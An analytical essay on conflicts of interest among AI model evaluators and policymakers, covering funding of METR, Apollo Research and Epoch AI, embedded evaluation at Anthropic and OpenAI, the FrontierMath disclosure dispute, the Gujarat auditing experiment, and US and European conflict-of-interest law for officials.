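### Donations or fees

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, which raised about $38 million for work by METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its income has grown quickly since then, and METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

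METR used to be open to donations from individual employees of frontier developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept any donation that these employees make or direct. The stricter rule may cost METR a lot. If Anthropic's employees gave it 0.1% of their $232 billion, it would receive $232 million, more than three times what it raised in those six months. It is sensible for the rule to cover gifts that employees direct, because many donors first move shares into a charitable account and later recommend where the money goes.

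METR also has a test for conflicts of interest among its own staff. It writes down the full details of any potential conflict, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports.

Apollo thinks that evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as inspectors do in older industries. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules:

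- Apollo doesn't accept work if the payment depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.
- Anyone with a financial interest in a developer stands aside from evaluating that developer.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The third rule is stricter than any the developers publish for their own safety staff. A researcher who left Anthropic for Apollo with unsold shares could not work on Anthropic's models until they had sold the shares, which most employees cannot do before spring 2027.

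The first rule prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 for each of two tests a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the next three years' work by 20 percentage points. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator an expected $600,000, even though no contract ties payment to the result.

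METR avoids this problem, but relying on donations has drawbacks too. Some critics object that its donors are paying for testing that the companies could easily afford themselves. Donors can also stop giving for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | None, but substantial free use of their models | Market-rate fees that don't depend on results |
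| Staff with a conflict of interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Anyone with a financial interest in the developer stands aside |
| What a developer could withdraw | Access | Access and the next contract |

### What money can't buy

METR makes significant use of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models. It could end much of this dependence by paying the normal price out of its $71 million. But developers don't sell access to the unreleased models they use internally, or to records of how they monitor them, and those may be the most important things for an evaluator to see.

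In its early years, METR worked under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no formal authority to warn anyone about what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that this work consisted of informal pilots and that METR did not yet have the formal access commitments it thought evaluators needed.

The terms had improved by February 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks of AI agents inside their companies. The companies could not veto the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

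However, each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose ten companies join an exercise on these terms and four have serious security problems. If two of those four withdraw without readers knowing, the report covers eight companies, two of which have problems, and the apparent rate falls from 40% to 25%.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions.

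METR acknowledged that it accepted this because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. That dependence affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

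METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is good practice. But research on self-serving bias suggests that evaluators will judge a claim to be weaker when publishing it might annoy the company that controls their access. It would help if METR held flattering claims to the same standard and had someone who never deals with the companies check that it did.

### Jobs, friends and families

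METR has to compete with the developers for staff. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, but as a nonprofit METR cannot offer shares, so an evaluator who moves to a developer can gain a great deal. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of getting a job at a developer that comes with $2 million in shares, and a harsh report would reduce this to 20%. The report would then have an expected cost to them of $200,000, even if they own no shares in the company and have never been paid by it.

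The main standard for disclosing such ties is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. One of several gaps the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman found in it is that its checklist asks only whether anyone on an evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the checklist answer for METR's November review of Anthropic was "No", even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

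Bak-Coleman drew on METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently told readers more than the checklist required. METR deserves credit for that, but disclosure was a weak remedy here. Apollo's practice of having people recuse themselves would have suited this case much better, provided that Apollo counts a possible job as a financial interest.

AEF-1's employment question misses some past ties to AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the examples of a former OpenAI employee who worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and a former OpenAI consultant who later helped the nonprofit Transluce evaluate one of OpenAI's models. Both would be covered by the rule at the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and it would be easy to adopt the same rule in AI.

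People also move in the other direction, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. These recruits know where to look for problems. They may also have shares they can't yet sell and friends whose work they now have to judge.

Evaluators can also have family ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. That would rule out an overlap with his time on the board, but a strict conflict-of-interest rule would also cover the period when he was in talks to join.

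METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that ties like these would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

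Both sides have a point, but some of these ties are much easier to cut than others. METR could rent a separate office, but it can't quickly train new researchers who have no friends at Anthropic.

### Donors with stakes in the developers

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money gains little independence if its funding comes from a foundation backed by the developer's investors. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round and named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested.

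Schmidt, Tallinn and Moskovitz are all linked to funding for outside evaluators. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. Epoch AI has received money from both organizations, from Tallinn directly, and from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell also funded the groups that inspected those companies. He thinks few would be reassured if the money passed through a nonprofit. He expects supporters to reply that some billionaire AI investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, as Moskovitz has, but he thinks this misses the point because the public still has to trust the arrangement.

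The comparison is fair but treats all donors' ties as equally serious. Tallinn has warned about human extinction from AI for years, so he may well want METR to publish bad news about a company he invested in. How much the evaluator depends on each donor also matters. METR names more than a dozen sources of money, including the British government's AI Security Institute and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and could probably survive losing one.

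Epoch depends much more on a single funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totalling about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is roughly 95% of the listed donations with a published amount. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. This makes sense for a charity's finances, but it also gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial stake in that progress.

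AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to find out what their donors own. A simple rule would be for evaluators to publish a donor's stake in a developer if it exceeds $1 million and the donor provides at least a tenth of the evaluator's income. Small donors could keep their privacy, and readers would learn about the stakes of donors whose withdrawal could close the organisation.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

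The best-known case of late disclosure also involves Epoch. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set of problems to check the results. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

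Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The public version differed from the one OpenAI had announced and probably used less computing power, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but the secrecy led many people to suspect that it had.

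The case is a mild example because it involved mathematics, not safety. A hidden sponsor of a test for biological weapons could do far more damage. The case also shows that good intentions are not enough if an evaluator signs away the right to disclose before it starts work. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It still works for OpenAI, including on a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and has done paid or joint work with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

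### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an inspector comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, and each factory chose and paid the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

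The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the factories, about a fifth, and repeated the measurements.
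4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Implausibly many of their readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors.

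The factories responded by modestly reducing their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of funding and results in medicine, because the researchers assigned factories to each system at random. However, they made all the changes together, so the effect of central payment alone is unknown. The problem in Gujarat was also closer to deliberate fraud than to the unconscious bias that may affect AI evaluators.

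### What AI could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, from which an independent nonprofit would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. At the time, that came to between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies, about as much as a large American company pays its financial auditors. AI spending has since grown greatly, and 0.05% of Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power would be $250 million.

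The fund would have to stay independent of the companies that pay into it. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that gets harsh reports can stop paying. A legal duty to contribute would prevent this, as would requiring payment five years in advance. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period and creating a protected channel for reporting interference.

Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, and a fund that sent it to test for biological weapons risks would waste its expertise. But the fund could choose at random among the three or four groups qualified for each kind of test. A developer would then have no reason to favour the most lenient group, and an evaluator would know that it couldn't lose the next job by writing a harsh report.

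Repeat checks may be the most useful element, and they suit AI better than factories because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. If outside groups carried out 20 major tests a year, a second team could repeat four of them on the same version without knowing the first team's results. That would catch careless or lenient testing. It would help less with judgements such as whether a safeguard is good enough, where two honest teams might disagree.

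A fund could pay bonuses for accuracy only if it knew the right answer. It could plant a hidden dangerous ability in some of the models it sends out and pay more to teams that find it. It shouldn't pay for agreement with the second team, since evaluators might then report whatever they expected the other team to say.

The Gujarat system also relied on a requirement that factories let the auditors in and on a regulator with real powers who read the reports. No fund can provide either of these. A centrally paid evaluator who needs a developer's permission for every test still has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

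### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, ideally with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei promised this at Anthropic in September, and Sam Altman later made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic will fund the work directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither existed yet.

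Accenture hardly needs the evaluation money. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Its other business is a more serious tie, because Accenture earns money by helping companies use AI and is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A finding that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for a firm that relies on it so heavily.

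Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was supposed to check, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business, but this is a coincidence and not evidence of how Accenture will behave.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November with four smaller organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

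In these arrangements, the developer's control over the evaluator's work is more worrying than the money. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the rest of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

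The arrangements include some useful protections. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the full report to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

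These terms are better than a silent exit, because readers can see where the evaluators met resistance. They still give evaluators much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

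Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so Goodfire may be assessing OpenAI while one of OpenAI's rivals owns part of Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake but wouldn't by itself prevent the assessment, as Bak-Coleman points out. American heart associations are stricter about a similar conflict. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss a guideline but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

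OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may be very useful for safety, but a company that could receive such an offer again shouldn't be the one telling the public whether OpenAI is safe.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. A required wait before joining the company is especially important for embedded staff, who spend months working alongside people who might hire them.

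### Licences and the law

A government could make these protections compulsory by licensing evaluators. The licence would specify which financial ties were allowed, and an evaluator that hid a financial tie could lose its licence.

Financial auditing in the United States already works much like this. Accounting firms that audit listed companies must register with a public board that inspects them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, bars these firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes a company's finance chief, the firm can't audit that company for a year. This penalises the firm as well as the person who moves, so the firm has a reason to watch for job talks between its auditors and the companies they audit.

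If the last rule applied to AI, METR could not assess Anthropic for a year after one of METR's evaluators took a senior job there. That might be too harsh while there are so few evaluators. A fairer version would bar the individual from such a job for a year and require a second team to repeat any test that person had worked on.

A government that licensed evaluators could refuse a licence to one whose findings it disliked. Expensive licensing requirements might also leave the work to a few large consulting firms with more commercial ties than METR has, and existing evaluators would have a financial interest in rules that kept out newcomers.

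Congress hasn't yet settled who pays outside evaluators. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, a proposed federal law, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

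When evaluators aren't licensed, their independence depends mostly on their own policies and on what each developer agrees to in a contract. METR and Apollo have fairly good policies, but a developer that finds them too strict can choose another evaluator. Even without a full licensing system, a law could remove much of the resulting pressure on evaluators by giving qualified ones a right of access that developers can't withdraw after a bad report.

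## Officials and policy advisers with holdings in AI

The officials who would write a law on access for evaluators may also own shares in AI companies. In the United States, they face much stricter rules than anyone inside the companies, and an official who works on a matter that affects their own finances can go to prison.

### The American criminal law

Under Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, executive branch employees commit a crime if they take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Prosecutors don't have to show that the financial interest changed the decision. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse or minor child count as the employee's own, as do those of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating about a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the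 employee broke the law wilfully.

A particular matter has to focus on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group such as frontier developers. A rule requiring those developers to test their models would qualify, but a plan to teach schoolchildren about AI would not, even if it greatly increased chatbot sales.

An official with a conflict can stand aside, sell the shares, rely on an exemption or ask for a waiver. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement data, had listed two for fiscal year 2026 by August. The law probably works mainly through the ethics officials who review the holdings of people taking office.

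### One developer or a broad fund

Federal regulations exempt small holdings, counting those of the official's spouse and young children:

| Holding | Exempt up to |
|---|---|
| Shares in a company that is a party to the matter, such as a contract | $15,000 |
| Shares affected by a general rule | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
| Funds that specialise in the affected industry | $50,000 |
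| Diversified funds | Any amount |

Suppose an official owns 160 Anthropic shares and is negotiating a government contract with the company. The shares were worth about $12,100 at their low on 24 November 2026, so the official could negotiate then, but would have had to stop by 4 December, when they reached a high of nearly $19,900. If the official switched to drafting a testing rule for every frontier developer, the higher limit would apply and the shares would be exempt again. The limits are arbitrary, but they make it easy to check whether a holding is exempt.

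A second official has $2 million in a diversified fund that holds 1% of its assets in Anthropic. The official's $20,000 exposure to Anthropic is larger than the first official's ever was, but the law exempts all of it. The exemption makes sense for decisions about a single company. The official would lose $2,000 if a strict ruling cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, but $19,800 if a lenient ruling led to an accident that cut the value of the fund's other holdings by 1%.

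The exemption for diversified funds is harder to defend when officials are considering whether all AI companies should slow down. In 2025, the largest technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If a slowdown cut the value of that third by 30%, an official with $2 million in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $200,000 but would still have no legal conflict of interest.

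Someone who sells $1 million of shares that cost $100,000 could owe $214,200 in federal tax at the top rate. Officials who have to sell can defer the tax by getting a certificate of divestiture before the sale and moving the money into diversified funds or government bonds within 60 days. They then owe the tax when they sell the new investment. Safety staff at a frontier developer who sold shares to end a conflict of interest could not defer the tax this way. Congress could fairly easily extend the relief to them.

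### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was a special government employee, a temporary position limited to 130 days of service. SFist (2025), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that he had agreed to serve only if he could keep working at Craft.

Sacks and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). Sacks was also selling his stakes in companies that build AI models or run huge data centres, such as xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo that Axios (2025) reported on in June 2025.

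The White House gave David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, ethics waivers for much of the rest of his holdings. The crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered general matters affecting the whole industry. It came a month after Trump fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics, the agency that oversees federal conflict-of-interest rules, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

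A waiver of this kind requires a written finding that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. The regulations allow the person making that finding to compare the holding with the official's total wealth. A $5 million stake is half the fortune of someone with $10 million, but only 0.5% of the fortune of someone with $1 billion. The comparison has some logic, since the billionaire would hardly notice the loss, but it also allows the richest officials to keep the largest stakes, which does little to build public confidence.

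Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website said nobody outside the government could check the crypto waiver's claims, because Sacks's financial disclosure form wasn't public. Sacks rejected the *Times* investigation, calling the newspaper a "hoax factory".

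The figure of 400 probably makes the conflict look larger than it was, because a software company that uses AI counts as having "ties" to it, and Craft's stake in any one firm may be small. But a policy that helped the whole industry could raise the value of most of these holdings at once. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Any influence of his holdings is hard to separate from that of his views, since a venture capitalist who sincerely thinks regulation harms innovation would give much the same advice without owning any shares.

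The weakest part of the arrangement was that the president's own lawyer decides on waivers for White House staff, so the office that wanted to hire Sacks also judged whether his investments mattered. The same lawyer let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick temporarily keep large banking and property investments, in a waiver that repeated the law almost word for word, according to NOTUS's *The White House Has Given Howard Lutnick a ‘Limited’ Waiver*. People would have had more reason to believe these conclusions if an independent ethics office had reached them.

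In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) asked Sacks whether he had exceeded his permitted days. Reuters reported that he left the post in March 2026, saying his time was up, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Its members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). Section 208 has an easier test for members of advisory committees, requiring that the need for a member's services outweigh the potential conflict. The government's drug advisers also used this test. Zuckerberg's stake in Meta is substantial, but an official could still decide that the government's need for his advice outweighs the conflict.

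### Who holds the main posts in late 2026

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, also left at the end of June 2026, to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). In July, Chris Fall resigned after three months as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models (Collins 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

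On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) listed between $250,001 and $500,000 in Alphabet and between $100,001 and $250,000 in Amazon. Both companies own stakes in Anthropic. He held the shares in an account that copied the S&P 500 by buying each company's stock separately, and he had more than $1 million in a fund tracking the same index. The law exempts the fund but not the account, although they hold mostly the same companies.

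In an ethics agreement published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, Clayton promised to sell his shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and 32 other companies within 90 days of his confirmation. The Senate confirmed him as Director of National Intelligence on 28 July (Behrmann (2026), in *Ex-SEC Chief Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence*), so his deadline was 26 October, three weeks after he took over the force. Until he sold a company's shares, he had to stay out of matters that affected it. It isn't clear from public records whether he met the deadline.

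Clayton is keeping more than $1 million in Apollo Global Management, an investment firm unrelated to the evaluator Apollo Research, and has promised to recuse himself from matters that affect the firm. He may have to do so more often than he expected, because the firm invests in data centres.

Less is clear about Bessent and Vance. Campaign Legal Center (2025) complained in July that Bessent had not publicly certified the sales his agreement required. The missing certificate didn't prove that he still owned anything he should have sold. Vance has to disclose his investments, but section 208 doesn't apply to presidents or vice-presidents.

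The government may also become a shareholder. Trump was considering this in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). If the government owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, delaying a release would cost it $5 billion if the delay cut the share price by a tenth. Section 208 would not apply, because no official would personally lose money, but a president whose government was short of money might still oppose the delay.

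### Members of Congress

Section 208 doesn't cover members of Congress either. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, they can own and trade shares in AI companies while writing laws about AI. They may not trade on private information they learn through their work, and they must report trades above $1,000 within 45 days. The usual penalty for a late report is $200.

A senator could therefore own $500,000 of Anthropic shares and vote on whether evaluators get access to its models. Constituents who found out could vote for someone else, which they can't do with a civil servant. But the senator's next election may be five years away, and a trade can be six weeks old before the public learns of it.

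In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would stop members from buying shares in individual companies but let them keep shares they already owned, so it would have left this senator's conflict in place.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies mainly on codes of conduct and on conditions agreed with each person. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for a slower race towards "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large models behind products such as ChatGPT) or tools for making them safe.

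Including safety tools was sensible because a taskforce that recommends more testing creates customers for companies that sell tests. The government also kept Hogarth's expertise, the kind that critics of strict rules fear losing.

The sale probably cost him a great deal. Anthropic was worth roughly $4 billion in 2023. Even allowing for the shares it has issued since, a stake sold then would probably have grown more than a hundredfold by the record close in December 2026. A candidate who expected that might have turned the job down. But with every funding round, an official who had kept the shares would have had more to lose from restraining Anthropic.

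The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to advise the European Commission on general-purpose AI models and warn it about serious risks. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and publish a declaration of their interests. The act sets no monetary limit on holdings, so the Commission has to decide what independence means. Depending on how strictly it reads the rule, it could exclude a professor whose laboratory has a grant from Google or might admit one with €50,000 of Alphabet shares. Almost every large software company now provides some kind of AI system, so a very strict reading would leave few candidates.

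### Moving between government and developers

Governments and AI developers often want the same experts. Paul Christiano served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, then as head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and later on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

People who join the US government must usually stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year. Clayton's agreement also applies this rule to the Pine Valley Golf Club, where he was a trustee. The period is two years if the employer gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 when they left, which might include letting a researcher keep unvested shares. Neither rule covers laws that apply to all developers. So a former Anthropic researcher who had sold their shares could start drafting a law on AI testing on their first day in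 government.

Senior officials who leave may not lobby their old agency for a year, and the most senior must wait two. They may never represent a company on a specific case they handled personally. But they can join an AI developer immediately and advise it behind the scenes. These rules limit what former officials can do for a new employer, but they do much less to address the hope of a job, which could affect an official's decisions long before negotiations begin.

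British rules are similar but weaker because they depend largely on people following advice. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up Hogarth's taskforce, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office. The government's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby ministers for either company until two years after he left office. He said he would give his pay to charity.

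Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, later helped found the AI developer Mistral and argued publicly for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act. He also sat on the French government's committee on generative AI. The French press reported that shares he had bought for €176 were worth about €23 million by the end of 2023. He denied any conflict of interest. A ban on lobbying former colleagues would not have stopped him from arguing for lighter rules in newspapers.

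Banning officials from joining developers for two years would be much more effective, but with so few developers, it would keep some specialists out of industry. The government could pay them during the wait. Paying 50 officials a year $300,000 each for one year would cost $15 million annually, which seems cheap for removing much of the pressure to please a future employer.

### Authors of policy proposals

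Policymakers also rely on experts who hold no office and aren't covered by these rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a well-known article by 17 researchers arguing that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. The article didn't disclose that five of the researchers had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies, including Databricks and World Labs.

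In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but it still didn't name those affiliations. The note was nearly useless to readers, who couldn't tell whether an author did weekend consulting or held a senior job at Meta.

Some of the ties were common knowledge among AI researchers, but the article was for policymakers, who were less likely to know about them. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, so a legislator would reasonably want to know that some of the people asking for more evidence ran companies that a new law might affect. The ties don't make the argument wrong. Twelve other people signed the article, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp.

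*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a report from RAND and the security company Irregular, discloses that two of its authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and that another co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. It also lists the recommendations that could bring each company more business.

Readers can compare those lists with the report's priorities. Five of the ten highest-ranked priorities match recommendations on the lists, such as rules on what AI agents may do. More than 20 leaders and experts supplied the rankings, which gives some protection against bias, but Irregular's staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave the disclosure to peer reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors' companies. Experiments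 on disclosure suggest that this is a good way to use it, because the reviewers could criticise the report without facing an adviser in person.

Even this statement has no entry for an author who works at Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that could also benefit from more spending on AI security.

### Whether officials should face stricter rules than safety staff

Officials face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than researchers at AI companies. An official who owns $20,000 of Anthropic shares could commit a crime by advising on a contract with the company, while an Anthropic researcher who owns $2 million of shares can write the risk report that the official reads before giving that advice.

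Part of this difference is justified. Officials can force people to obey them, and citizens can't switch governments the way customers can switch chatbots. An official with shares in one developer could also use public power against its rivals. People know that Anthropic's staff work for Anthropic and can discount what they say about it, whereas an official claims to speak for the public.

These reasons justify strict rules for officials more than they justify lax rules for safety staff. AI developers' own staff make release decisions that an official would make in many other industries, and the people a dangerous model might harm didn't choose those staff either. Discounting what safety staff say does little to help an official who has no independent report to consult.

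A developer could apply the officials' $15,000 limit to employees who approve releases or write the safety claims that governments rely on. It could give them a fixed period to sell, like Clayton's 90 days, starting when the lock-up ends, and let someone outside the company decide on any waivers. Even these jobs don't need a criminal law like section 208, and applying it to everyone at Anthropic would be absurd.
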